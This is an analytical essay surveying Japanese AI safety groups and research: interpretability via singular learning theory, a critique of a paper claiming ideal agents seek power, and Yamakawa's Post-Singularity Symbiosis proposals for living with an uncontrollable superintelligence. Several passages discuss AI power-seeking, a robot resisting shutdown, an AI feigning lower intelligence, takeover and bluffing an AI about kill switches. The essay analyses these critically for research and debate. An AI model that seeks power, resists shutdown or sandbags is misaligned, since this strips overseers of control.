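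Noeon's system stores knowledge as a graph, in which labelled links connect concepts. One link might record that a medicine is dangerous to take with another. A doctor could read that link and correct it, whereas a language model spreads the same fact across a huge number of parameters. Ichisugi made a similar case in 2008 for machines built from parts that engineers understand. Readable links are an advantage, but someone who can check any one of them may still be unable to predict what the system will do with ten million. If Noeon succeeds, it will also add another company to the race for AGI.

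Koskinen's estimates for the other groups show how little money there is:

| Group | Size in mid-2026 | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, some of it presented at leading machine learning conferences |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
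| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks, outreach to researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month | Telling the public about extreme risks |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Half a salary | Teaching ARENA, a British course in technical AI safety |

The government's Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has far more money and a different task. It opened in February 2024, after the G7 countries agreed on principles for advanced AI in the Hiroshima AI Process. J-AISI (2026) describes its job as supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan and building international consensus, so that people can use AI safely. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and J-AISI has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its guides explain how companies can evaluate their systems or test them by attacking them. J-AISI's *Factsheet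 of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) notes that Japan relies mainly on guidelines rather than binding rules. ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo spend much of their time on whether people could control or live with machines far more capable than today's, which is not J-AISI's main concern. Koskinen reported that J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026 and about $56 million in the latest supplementary budget, but ran no grant programmes and had published no evaluations of frontier models.

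### Takahashi's map of alignment

In his June 2024 talk, Takahashi argued that the usual idea of alignment is too narrow because AI keeps changing and never operates in isolation. He divided the field by whether researchers study one system or a whole society, and whether they study current or future AI.

| | Today's AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| One system | (a) Make AI follow the intentions of its developers and users, and prevent misuse | (c) Control more capable and autonomous AI, and align it with human values |
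| A society | (b) Achieve a harmonious society of humans and AIs | (d) Achieve a harmonious society of humans, AIs and AGIs |

The bottom row covers problems that remain even if every machine does what its owner wants. If two companies in a price war each have a perfectly obedient AI, the AIs will fight it too. Kurihara's flash crash is another example, because every trading program in it works as its engineers intended.

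However, success is harder to recognise in the bottom row. Researchers can check whether a chatbot obeyed an instruction, but people disagree about what a harmonious society looks like, and a society may be quiet only because nobody can object. The rows also aren't independent, because if nobody solves (c), any harmony in (d) will depend on AGIs that people can't control.

Takahashi placed five ALIGN projects on the map. Hayashi's work on interpretability fits best in (a), and could help with (c) if it works on larger models. A theory of consciousness by Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa is relevant to (c) and (d), since people may have obligations to a conscious machine. The other three belong in (d): Takahashi's own 2018 scenarios, Post-Singularity Symbiosis, and a study by Hayashi and Yamakawa of whether a mixed society could be stable. None of the five is mainly about (b), which is closest to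 what Japanese ministries were already discussing.

Researchers outside Japan are also interested in the questions in the bottom row. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AIs could gradually take over the economy, culture and government without anyone intending harm. AI Safety Tokyo held a seminar on the paper. ALIGN stands out for devoting most of its early research to such questions.

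Hayashi had a practical reason to choose work that doesn't require building AGI. In his 2025 slides, he wrote that Japan wasn't even in the AGI race, in which he thought only laboratories around San Francisco, Beijing and Shanghai could compete. But he argued that outsiders could still contribute to safety, pointing out that OpenAI had invited outside researchers to test its o3 model before releasing it.

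### Finding the moment when a network learns

Hayashi's interpretability project aims to identify when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns a structure in its training data. This could save developers a lot of work, because if they knew that a model had acquired a new ability at step 40,000 of training, they could compare the model just before and after that step.

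The project uses singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. The theory applies to models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings work equally well. For example, if one connection in a neural network has a weight of zero, the weight of the next connection may make no difference.

The theory measures this slack with the learning coefficient, λ. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings whose error is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

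*V*(ε) ∝ ε<sup>λ</sup>

Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*² + *b*². The settings with error at most ε form a disc with area πε, so if ε falls by a factor of 100, the area does too. This gives λ = 1. Now suppose *b* has no effect and the error is just *a*². The settings with error at most ε now form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The same change in ε shrinks the strip by a factor of only 10, so λ = ½. In both cases, 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the error.

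The coefficient also helps to predict what a network will learn. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, prefers the type of solution with the lowest free energy:

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average error. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a detailed one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 50. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 135 and 395, so the learner selects the crude solution. After 20,000 examples, they are about 2,050 and 1,495, so it selects the detailed one. The free energies are equal at about 8,100 examples, where the learner should switch fairly suddenly and λ should jump from 5 to 50.

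ALIGN's researchers planned to track the learning coefficient at each training step and look for such changes. Takahashi listed their paper as under review in June 2024. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a similar study in English, measured a local version of the coefficient, which describes how much a network's current parameters can vary with little effect on its loss. The study divided training into stages wherever the coefficient's curve reached a peak, trough or plateau, then checked separately whether the network's internal structure and behaviour had changed. Most stages matched such a change. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to separate components of a small transformer in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and tracked how they specialised.

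These results are encouraging, but the theory fits real training imperfectly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that most of its results concern Bayesian learners, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections. Gradient descent may not find the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer. *When does the local learning coefficient track circuit* reports tests of the coefficient and concludes that the strongest claims for it as a stand-alone detector of new circuits were "basically a mirage". The coefficient doesn't show what a model has learned, so it is probably more useful for deciding when to examine the model than as a substitute for examining it.

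Singular learning theory originated in Japan as a statistical theory, but ALIGN seems to have learned of its use in alignment from abroad. Hayashi's slides cite Watanabe's 2009 book alongside six English-language works by alignment researchers, several of them at Timaeus, a research group that specialises in the theory. Two Timaeus members spoke at TAIS in 2024. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) has a section on alignment that refers to this newer work.

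### Interpretability at a Japanese conference

In May 2025, JSAI's annual conference included a session on interpretability with five 20-minute talks. Ryota Takatsuki, of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo, organised it with three colleagues from universities, a public research institute and the internet company CyberAgent. Two talks had co-authors from ALIGN, including one by Takatsuki, Fujisawa, Kanai and a researcher in Montreal. Yutaka Matsuo, who helped start the brain-inspired AI seminars in 2013, co-wrote another.

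This session is some of the best evidence that alignment-related work has reached ordinary Japanese computer science. The speakers came from several laboratories and could take part without accepting that AI might kill everyone. But many people study interpretability out of scientific curiosity or to improve models, so the session doesn't show that five more teams are worried about AGI.

AI Safety Tokyo once held a seminar on whether interpretability research is useless. The group described it as tractable, mathematically appealing, easy to teach and publishable in ordinary journals. Those qualities would explain why interpretability spread in Japan faster than other kinds of alignment research, whether or not it is useful.

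### Could a society with superintelligences be stable?

Hayashi and Yamakawa's study of mixed societies draws more on Japanese research. It uses collective predictive coding, a theory that the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University proposed in 2023. Predictive coding is the idea that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. Taniguchi extended this idea to groups, suggesting that people settle on shared words and beliefs as if the whole group were one brain trying to predict what all its members will experience.

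In a simple model of the process, two robots look at the same object. One proposes a name for it, and the other compares how well that name and its own current name fit what it sees. It always accepts a name that fits better, and half the time it accepts one that fits only half as well. Neither robot has access to the other's internal state, but over many rounds they choose names much as a single Bayesian reasoner would if it had both robots' observations.

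Hayashi and Yamakawa wanted to know whether a system of humans, AIs and superintelligences has stable states, and under what conditions. According to Takahashi, they treated variational free energy as a score for the whole system and analysed how it behaves. Roughly, this score is high when the group's shared beliefs predict its members' experience badly or are needlessly complicated. A state is stable if any small change raises the score. The paper was still in preparation in June 2024.

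Finding a stable state would not be enough to reassure anyone. Suppose people and a superintelligence disagree about how to use the land, with people at 0 on a scale and the superintelligence at 10. Let *x* be the position that people come to accept and *y* the position that the superintelligence accepts, and let the system's score be

*x*² + 100(10 − *y*)² + 10(*x* − *y*)²

The superintelligence is a hundred times as stubborn as people are, and disagreement harms both. The score is lowest when *x* is about 9.0 and *y* is about 9.9. This society is stable, but people have given up nine-tenths of what they wanted, and an Earth with no people might be even more stable.

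The method also assumes that everyone is, in effect, improving the same score. This is reasonable for robots that both benefit from agreeing on a name, but a burglar and a guard have no such common interest. If the guard watches the door, the burglar tries the window, and if the guard moves to the window, the burglar returns to the door, so the two may keep switching forever. A superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would be more like the burglar, and an analysis based on a shared score could miss the danger entirely.

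Taniguchi's theory builds on the free energy principle of the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, so even this project is only partly Japanese in origin. Hayashi reported that Friston praised the theory enthusiastically when Taniguchi presented it to him in February 2025. Friston was well qualified to judge the theory, but he may have been sympathetic because it extends his own work.

### Aligning AI with the constitution

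Yoshinori Okamoto's *AI Alignment and Constitution* (2024) proposed a "Human Rights Protection AI" to uphold Japan's constitution and laws. Okamoto, who later helped to propose Post-Singularity Symbiosis, also stated an "Optimization Prohibition Theorem", proved under certain assumptions, to warn against alignment methods that rely on optimisation. A second system, "Relative Value AI", would obey the theorem and consult the Human Rights Protection AI to protect other people's values.

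A constitution has an advantage over a score because a right is supposed to protect a person however many others would benefit, whereas an AI that maximises average happiness might sacrifice one person to please a million. But rights conflict, and judges spend years arguing about what a few words in a constitution mean. Okamoto's AI would have to settle such arguments itself or wait for a court.

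### Does a perfect agent seek power?

Hayashi and Takahashi argued in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power both for its own sake and for the rewards it brings. If they are right, giving an AI a harmless goal may not be enough to stop it from seeking power.

They began with Hutter's ideal agent, which is known as AIXI. After a history *h*, it picks the action *a* that maximises

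Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*(ν | *h*) *Q*\*<sub>ν</sub>(*h*, *a*)

Here *w* is the probability it gives to each computable world ν, and *Q*\*<sub>ν</sub> is the future reward it would get in that world if it took action *a* and then acted perfectly. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which avoids this impossible search by predicting its own behaviour. Self-AIXI considers many policies, or rules for choosing actions, and weights each by how well it has predicted the agent's actions. The weighted average is called ζ. The agent then picks the action that looks best if it keeps behaving as ζ predicts.

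The other ingredient is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect what happens to it. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state it ends up in. An agent in a room with four doors to different places has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. With two doors it has 1 bit, and in a locked cell it has none. Four doors that all lead to the same corridor also give it none, because its choice makes no difference.

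Empowerment is hard to calculate, so researchers often use an approximation called variational empowerment. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability of a sequence of actions before anyone sees the result, *p*<sub>1</sub> the true probability after seeing it, and *q* an estimate of *p*<sub>1</sub>. Variational empowerment is the largest average value of ln(*q*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) that any available estimate *q* can achieve.
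2. This splits into two parts: ln(*q*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) = ln(*q*/*p*<sub>1</sub>) + ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>).
3. The average of the last part is the true empowerment. The average of the part before it is −*D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* is from *p*<sub>1</sub>. So variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus *D*.
4. Hayashi and Takahashi set *p*<sub>1</sub> equal to the optimal policy, π\*, and *q* equal to Self-AIXI's prediction of itself, ζ. *D* then measures how far the agent is from behaving optimally.
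5. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\*, so *D* falls to zero and variational empowerment rises to its maximum.

They also showed that one version of Friston's free energy includes variational empowerment as a negative term. In their view, an agent that minimises free energy therefore seeks both accurate predictions and control.

The algebra in the first three steps is standard, but the conclusion about power doesn't follow. When *D* falls to zero, the approximation equals the agent's true empowerment, which need not have increased. Suppose *D* falls from 0.5 bits to zero in the four-door room. Variational empowerment rises from 1.5 bits to 2, but true empowerment stays at 2 bits because the room still has four doors. An agent in a locked cell could learn perfectly and still have no empowerment. The derivation doesn't show that either agent has a reason to look for a room with more doors.

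The fourth step also has a problem, because it treats two different probabilities as the same. *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the agent took a particular door, given where it ended up, while a policy gives the probability that the agent will choose that door, given what it knows beforehand. If the optimal policy is always to take the left door, the agent's choice carries no information, although the room offers 2 bits of empowerment.

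Hayashi and Takahashi also changed Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions by subtracting λ ln(π\*/ζ) from each action's score, where λ is a weight unrelated to the learning coefficient. They wanted this to push the agent towards optimal behaviour. But if the optimal policy π\* takes an action 90% of the time and ζ predicts it only 30% of the time, a λ of 1 lowers the action's score by ln 3, or about 1.1, which discourages a good action. A negative λ would have the intended effect. Their appendix uses a positive λ in one place and a negative one in another, so this may be a slip that they could easily fix. A harder problem is that the rule refers to the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find.

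### What the paper implies about power-seeking

Earlier researchers, such as Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, mostly followed Omohundro in explaining power-seeking as a way to get more reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi imagined an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that cares only about that reward would be indifferent, but one that values empowerment would choose the region with more options.

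This argument applies to any agent whose designers reward it for keeping its options open, whether or not the theorem about ideal agents is right. Suppose the hospital robot has delivered all its medicine by 11.55, and the nurse will arrive at noon to switch it off. It has no more points to earn, so under Omohundro's argument it has no reason to avoid her. But if its designers also gave it a bonus of one point for each bit of empowerment, it would lose up to 2 points an hour by letting her switch it off.

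Researchers have used such bonuses since at least 2015 because they help an agent explore instead of settling for the first strategy that works. Designers could reduce the bonus to zero before putting the robot in a hospital, though the robot might still keep some habits from its training. Hayashi and Takahashi mention gradual reduction as an option. They also warned that even an AI scientist with a pure interest in truth could seek power, which is plausible if its curiosity takes this form. An AI scientist that was curious about only one question and stopped once it had the answer would be less worrying.

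In his slides four months later, Hayashi presented this as a dilemma for AGI developers. He argued that an agent can't reach AIXI's level without maximising empowerment, so developers have to make their agents more autonomous. More autonomous agents, he said, tend to ignore their users' instructions. The dilemma depends on the weakest steps of the proof. It also treats AIXI as the target, although people have general intelligence and are far below AIXI's level.

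The paper was written in Japan, but most of its ideas came from abroad. Hutter devised AIXI, Friston proposed the free energy principle, and a team in Britain introduced empowerment. The question of why AIs would seek power goes back at least to Omohundro. Japanese researchers combined these ideas in a new way, with comments from Yamakawa and David Dalrymple ("davidad"), an alignment researcher at the British agency ARIA.

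### How much of the work follows English-language agendas?

Counting topics gives a rough estimate of how much of this work follows English-language agendas. An item counts if English-language researchers had already made its main question part of AI safety, even if the person answering it is Japanese. An interpretability paper from Tokyo therefore counts, but a seminar on Japanese AI law does not.

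| Activity | Items | Follow an English-language agenda |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tokyo's seminars | 19 | 17 |
| Research linked to ALIGN | 9 | 5 |
| Courses | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 24 |

The seminars are those AI Safety Tokyo lists on its website, excluding nine business classes and two sessions on general machine learning. The two counted as local were a seminar on Japan's AI Promotion Act and Hayashi's talk on empowerment. The talk counts as local in this row because AI Safety Tokyo presented it as safety research from Japan, but Hayashi's paper counts as following an English-language agenda.

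The other research that follows such agendas consists of the project on singular learning theory, Takahashi's scenarios and the two conference talks with ALIGN co-authors. The local research consists of Post-Singularity Symbiosis, the study of stable societies, the theory of consciousness and Okamoto's work on constitutional AI. ARENA and the courses from BlueDot, a British organisation, came from abroad. ALIGN's introductory course counts as local because it was in Japanese, though it may well have taught imported material.

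About three-quarters of the activity follows English-language agendas. The figure would be 84% if the theory of consciousness and ALIGN's course were counted as following them too, and 74% if singular learning theory were counted as local because Watanabe invented it. The count gives a one-hour seminar the same weight as a year of research. It also leaves out Noeon, Shiba AI Lab and the independent researchers, and including them could change the result considerably.

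The difference between teaching and research is probably more reliable than the total. The seminars and courses mostly cover work by American and British researchers, as expected in a country where the field is new. ALIGN's research is much more evenly divided, and two of its four local projects study how people could live with a superintelligence rather than how to control one.

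## Post-Singularity Symbiosis, 2023 to 2024

Yamakawa helped found WBAI, hoping to build an AGI that would live in harmony with people. By 2023 he expected machines to eventually escape human control and had begun to write about what should happen then. He first argued that people should hand over power voluntarily. In 2024 he proposed Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS), a field of research on how people could survive after losing control.

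### The life revolution

In 2023, Yamakawa and Matsuo argued for a "life revolution" in which people would hand control of technology to a society of digital life forms, meaning AI systems that can maintain and reproduce themselves.

They first looked for a goal that all life could share, because they thought that powerful beings without one would fight over resources. In a universe that tends towards disorder, a living thing persists by copying and repairing itself, which it can do only if the information that describes it survives. They therefore took the "survival of information" to be life's universal goal. They admitted that this didn't strictly follow, but they had found no better candidate.

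The goal of preserving information makes the handover much easier to defend, since information can survive without people, but the goal is doubtful. Genes that are copied more often become more common, but that doesn't give a salmon the goal of preserving information, and people routinely use contraception, which prevents their genes from being copied.

The rest of the argument is that powerful technology isn't safe in the hands of organic life. Living things multiply exponentially in a finite world, so they compete for resources, and groups that restrain themselves lose. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 members each, and one grows by 1% a generation while the other grows by 5%. After 100 generations, the first has about 2,700 members and the second about 131,500. Animals also favour others like themselves, which turns competition between individuals into conflict between groups. None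 of this threatened life as a whole until humans invented nuclear weapons and genetic engineering.

Modern people don't fit this picture very well. Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010, even though food is plentiful. Yamakawa and Matsuo could answer that people now compete by consuming more rather than by having more children. But that would be a problem of habits and institutions, and they would need a reason to think people can't change those.

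### Seventeen problems and seventeen solutions

Yamakawa and Matsuo set out their argument in a type of diagram engineers use to study accidents and failures. The left side starts with one large problem, K-1, that the rulers of technology might destroy one another, and breaks it down into smaller problems, ending with seven concrete ones, K-11 to K-17. In the middle, digital technology solves each of the seven. On the right, the solutions combine step by step to solve K-1.

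| | Problem for organic life | Digital solution |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Bodies and brains can reproduce only by copying themselves | Factories can build any design |
| 12 | Evolution tests only designs close to existing ones | Simulations can test very different designs |
| 13 | Only members of the same species share genes | The whole society shares design data |
| 14 | Unreliable communication breeds suspicion | Reliable links help to build trust |
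| 15 | Brains have limited computing power | Computers can have far more |
| 16 | Intelligent individuals cling to life because death is permanent | Individuals can sleep and restart |
| 17 | Genetic information survives only through wasteful copying | Digital storage is cheap |

Genes last only as long as living bodies carry them, so a species wastes resources keeping many nearly identical copies alive. A digital design could be stored on a disk, so a digital society could use far fewer resources by keeping most of its members dormant until the others needed them.

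This is a good way to find the causes of a known failure, but it is less good at showing that a replacement will be safe, because the new design may have faults that aren't on the diagram. Copying is an obvious example. Yamakawa and Matsuo blamed exponential replication for much of the trouble, but software can copy itself far faster than animals can. A program that doubled every hour would have nearly 17 million copies after a day, if enough computers were available. Programs that used more resources would crowd out those that used less, just as the faster-growing group does.

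Yamakawa and Matsuo's answer was the goal management system from Yamakawa's 2019 paper on peacekeeping, in which agents check one another's goals. Peace would then come from enforcement, and being digital would only make enforcement easier. They were comparing organic life as it is with digital life as a good designer might arrange it. Human society would also be more peaceful if everyone had the same ultimate goal and people honestly checked one another's goals.

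### From the survival of life to the survival of people

If digital life would last longer, that would be good for life in the broadest sense, but people are only a small part of it. Yamakawa and Matsuo wrote that the goal would be met if information about life on Earth, including people, passed into the future. By that standard, even an extinct species such as the dodo has partly survived, because scientists have sequenced its genome.

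Yamakawa and Matsuo also sketched a "soft landing" for humanity. Machines would at first need human minds, and later would need people only for physical work that robots couldn't do. Once robots did everything better, people would depend on the machines without contributing anything. The two researchers acknowledged that by then the digital society might have dropped any friendly values it had started with.

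They proposed that "digital sapiences" speak for people. These digital beings would inherit human culture and patterns from human bodies, brains and genes, and some would be copies of particular people. They would think fast enough to deal with the other machines and might persuade those machines to care about organic humans. But digital sapiences would keep their place only as long as they contributed something, so people would rely on representatives who might become useless themselves.

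Yamakawa and Matsuo borrowed the scenario's three stages from the physicist Max Tegmark. In the first, property rights allow humans and machines to coexist. In the second, a "protector god" looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. In the third and last, machines replace all people, who see them as worthy descendants. Yamakawa and Matsuo named the discomfort this might cause as a limitation of their paper. They recommended the plan as the next best option if people can't stop fighting or squandering resources, or if they lose their position to AI. They also urged people to raise digital life "with parental love".

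Yamakawa later withdrew the paper from a journal and rewrote its first half for a robotics conference. The new version, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024), puts more emphasis on human survival and concludes that a digital society could become "a stable foundation for sustaining human society". However, it omits the second half of the original, which discussed what would happen to people. The remaining argument shows at most that a digital society could sustain itself, and a stable society can still treat some of its members badly.

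### Would a superintelligence be kind?

If a digital society doesn't need people, their survival depends on whether it cares about them. Yamakawa had already reached this conclusion in a paper published in Japanese in November 2023. The English version, *Investigating Alternative Futures* (Yamakawa, 2024), includes a flowchart of where superintelligence might lead. The first questions are whether superintelligence is technically possible, whether people can stop the race to build it, and whether they can keep it under control. If they build it and lose control, the next question is whether it is benevolent towards life on Earth.

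Yamakawa took up that question again in early 2024 in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024), which discussed a superintelligence that values all sentient beings regardless of their usefulness to it. He presented this as a hopeful response to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The thesis therefore allows universal altruism, but also goals such as counting grains of sand, so Yamakawa needed to show that altruism is likely, or that people could make it likely. He examined two ways it might develop.

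One idea is that a superintelligence might become altruistic to secure its own survival within a society. This makes some sense if it lives among equals. Suppose it earns 10 units a year by trading with another superintelligence. It could seize 15 units by betraying its partner, but then nobody would trade with it again. If it expects to trade for more than a year and a half, it does better by staying honest. But people might have only 0.1 units a year to offer, while their land is worth 15. The superintelligence would need 150 years of trade with them to earn what it could seize at once.

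This pathway would protect people only if the other superintelligences punished the theft, perhaps because they saw cruelty to the weak as a sign of an untrustworthy partner. Even then, it would produce kindness that is advantageous, whereas universal altruism is concern for others whether or not it is advantageous. The LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence* makes the same distinction between caring about people for their own sake and helping them as a means to something else.

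Kindness that begins because it is useful can become sincere. Cooperation helped our ancestors survive, and people now care about their friends even when they have nothing to gain. Something similar might happen to machines whose values formed over a long history of cooperation. Unlike people, though, a superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own feelings when a friend stops being useful.

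The other pathway is autonomous exploration of values. A superintelligence might reconsider its goals and come to pursue truth, beauty and goodness. But it needs some standard for preferring one value to another. If it judges new values by how well they serve its present goals, it will keep those goals, as Omohundro predicted. If it uses another standard, someone has to explain where that standard comes from and why it would favour people.

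In the flowchart paper, Yamakawa had suggested one from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that an agent acting for a purpose needs freedom and the means to act, so it claims a right to them. It claims this right only because it is an agent, so consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other agent, including people. The weak point is the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't conclude that she ought to protect her opponent's. A superintelligence strong enough to take what it needs might never have to claim any rights.

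These arguments show that a kind superintelligence is possible, which every side of this debate could accept. They don't support Yamakawa's stronger conclusion that universal altruism can be "a realistic and promising prospect." A few months earlier, he had written, more accurately, that there was no established theory on whether advanced AI would be benevolent.

Even a benevolent superintelligence might not protect people. A further question in the flowchart is whether it would reduce suffering by reducing life. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had imagined an AI that decides, out of compassion, that it would be better if no more beings capable of suffering were born. It would treat living people gently but prevent further births until humanity died out. As a hypothetical example, if a superintelligence had a 50% chance of being benevolent, and one in five benevolent ones reasoned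 this way, the chance that it would protect people would be only 40%. Any such risk makes "concern for all sentient beings" a less reassuring goal than it sounds.

### The proposal for a new field

Yamakawa brought these ideas together on 20 June 2024. In a LessWrong post, Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, started from the premise that people cannot control superintelligence as they wish, and divided it into three parts:

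1. **Arrival.** A superintelligence beyond human control will probably appear, because the technology is advancing and it is hard to stop.
2. **Self-continuation.** A superintelligence that survives will be motivated to maintain its software and the hardware that runs it.
3. **Conditional preservation.** Accepting this, people should look for ways to adapt while keeping their present values as far as they can.

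He tentatively defined PSS as an interdisciplinary and preventive field. It would study how humanity could adapt and survive, with its values as intact as possible, in a world where a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence. He divided the work into three areas, and the table gives two of his suggested topics for each.

| Area | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence analysis | Understand its motives and behaviour | Simulate how values develop among many agents; estimate when people stop being useful to it |
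| Superintelligence guidance | Influence it in people's favour | Encourage universal altruism; manage its early growth until it is stable |
| Human enhancement | Help people to adapt | Find purpose in life without traditional work; build decentralised societies that limit the damage from its failures |

Some topics are much more practical than others. Economists and sociologists could already study life without work by looking at lottery winners or early retirees. Simulations are harder to interpret because a programmer has to choose the simulated agents' goals and how they learn. If altruism emerges, it may reflect those choices more than how a superintelligence would behave. Yamakawa also suggested settling space to make extinction less likely, though he admitted that this might not help against a superintelligence actively trying to harm people.

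He drafted ten principles for human survival, such as cultivating abilities that AI lacks and viewing AI as a partner. Several would be sensible under any circumstances. The advice to avoid domination by a single AI is harder to follow, because a superintelligence already dominates the post-singularity world by definition.

The post attracted little attention, with 7 points and one comment shown on Yamakawa's profile page. The comment came from Okamoto, who by then had helped to write the next version, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024). That version added the well-being of AI and good relations between AI and humans to the field's aims. Yamakawa pursued this interest further in his 2025 manifesto.

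### Is control really impossible?

None of the three parts of the premise shows that people can't control a superintelligence. The first assumes this by describing a superintelligence as beyond human control. The second describes a reason for it to resist control but doesn't show that it could. The third only states an aim.

In 2023 Yamakawa and Matsuo gave one reason, that a decade of discussion had produced no effective solution. The flowchart paper adds that people control fierce animals by being cleverer, so they would probably struggle to control something cleverer than themselves for long. It also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the claim that no foolproof method exists.

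These are reasons to think control will be difficult, but they don't prove it will fail. Flying is very safe even though there is no foolproof way to prevent plane crashes. However, flying became safe because investigators learned from each crash, and nobody may be around to learn from a superintelligence that gets out of control. So it is reasonable to believe that control might fail, and the case for PSS requires no stronger claim. Yamakawa acknowledged that superintelligence might take more than 100 years to arrive, humanity might decide to stop developing it, or someone might find a revolutionary way to control it.

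### Guidance without control

In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi (2024) proposed "superintelligent ethics induction" as a way people might guide a superintelligence they can't control. People would use strategic interventions to make it more likely that the superintelligence develops altruism by itself, rather than impose human values on it. Yamakawa and Hayashi planned to study this by simulating social and economic relations between people and a superintelligence.

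People might influence a superintelligence they can't control by shaping its values while it is still weak and hoping that those values last. Similarly, parents can't give orders to a 40-year-old daughter, but how they raised her still affects how she treats them.

Yamakawa had already given a reason to doubt that the values people instil in an AI by guidance would last. He and Matsuo argued that even an AI with goals that serve people would become more concerned with its own survival over time, and would increasingly ignore goals that came from outside. If so, those values should fade too. If they can last, alignment has a better chance than he thought, and there is less need for Post-Singularity Symbiosis.

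He could escape this dilemma if altruism were a special case, a value that a superintelligence tends to reach on its own and then keep. People would only have to nudge it in a direction it already tended to go. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on the two pathways to altruism.

People may also be unable to tell which way to nudge. The computer scientist Conitzer imagined ants that had aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans were good at things ants understand, such as building bridges and defence, but their alignment kept them from doing science. "Be altruistic" is a broader instruction than "build bridges", so it might survive better in a mind far beyond ours, but the ants could not check how the humans interpreted it.

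### Bluffing about a kill switch

One guidance topic is making superintelligence more robust against attack. Yamakawa suggested having people act as attackers, developing real weapons such as a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, and deceiving the superintelligence into thinking that humanity has kill switches. He warned that these methods needed careful thought because they "could destroy the trust between humanity and superintelligence".

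A bluff can work even if the other side is mostly sure it is one. Suppose a superintelligence would gain 10 units by turning on people and lose 100 if they had a working switch. It should leave them alone if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the switch is real. But the same belief gives it a reason to find whoever holds the switch and disarm them first, which would also be a drawback of a real switch.

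Another problem is that a superintelligence might well know about this bluff, because Yamakawa proposed it on a public website and developers train AI on text from the internet.

The conflict with trust is more serious than his warning suggests. Under PSS, people are meant to become partners of a superintelligence they can't force to cooperate, so their honesty is one of the few things they can offer. If the superintelligence caught them lying about a weapon, it would have good reason to doubt their other promises.

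The stated purpose is also odd, because success would make the superintelligence better at withstanding human attacks and reduce people's remaining power over it. The exercise makes sense if the main danger is that an unstable superintelligence collapses and kills people in the process, but it makes things worse if the main danger is a stable one that doesn't care about people.

### What happens when people stop being useful?

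PSS includes research on what people are worth to a superintelligence and when that value runs out. Yamakawa gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, whose training began with records of human games. The example isn't encouraging, because AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

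Physical work may stay useful for longer, because AI needs chips and chip factories need people. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (July 2024), Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without human help, including ones for repairing itself, finding raw materials and building new hardware. He then asked language models to rate how hard each would be to achieve. Most of the results suggested that AI would need more than a century to become fully independent on its own, or several decades with people's full support.

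He advised against putting too much trust in these estimates, which could reverse when the same survey was repeated. In his first run with Google's Gemini, the model rated the technologies as harder to achieve without people, as the other models did, but in the second it rated them as easiest for machines alone in space.

While an AI still depends on human labour, people could use that labour to bargain with it, and they could prolong the dependence by delaying the technologies that would replace them. Yamakawa saw that this might start the conflict they were trying to avoid, because an AI that wanted to survive would resist. He had noted in the flowchart paper that an AI in this position might pretend to be less intelligent than it is until it no longer needed people.

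People can always trade with something better than them at everything if they specialise in what they do least badly, but this doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed, and their numbers collapsed. A superintelligence that valued people only for their labour might likewise conclude that their labour was worth less than the land needed to feed them. The programme therefore depends on altruism in the long run, because altruism is its only value that doesn't depend on people being useful.

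### Preparation or surrender?

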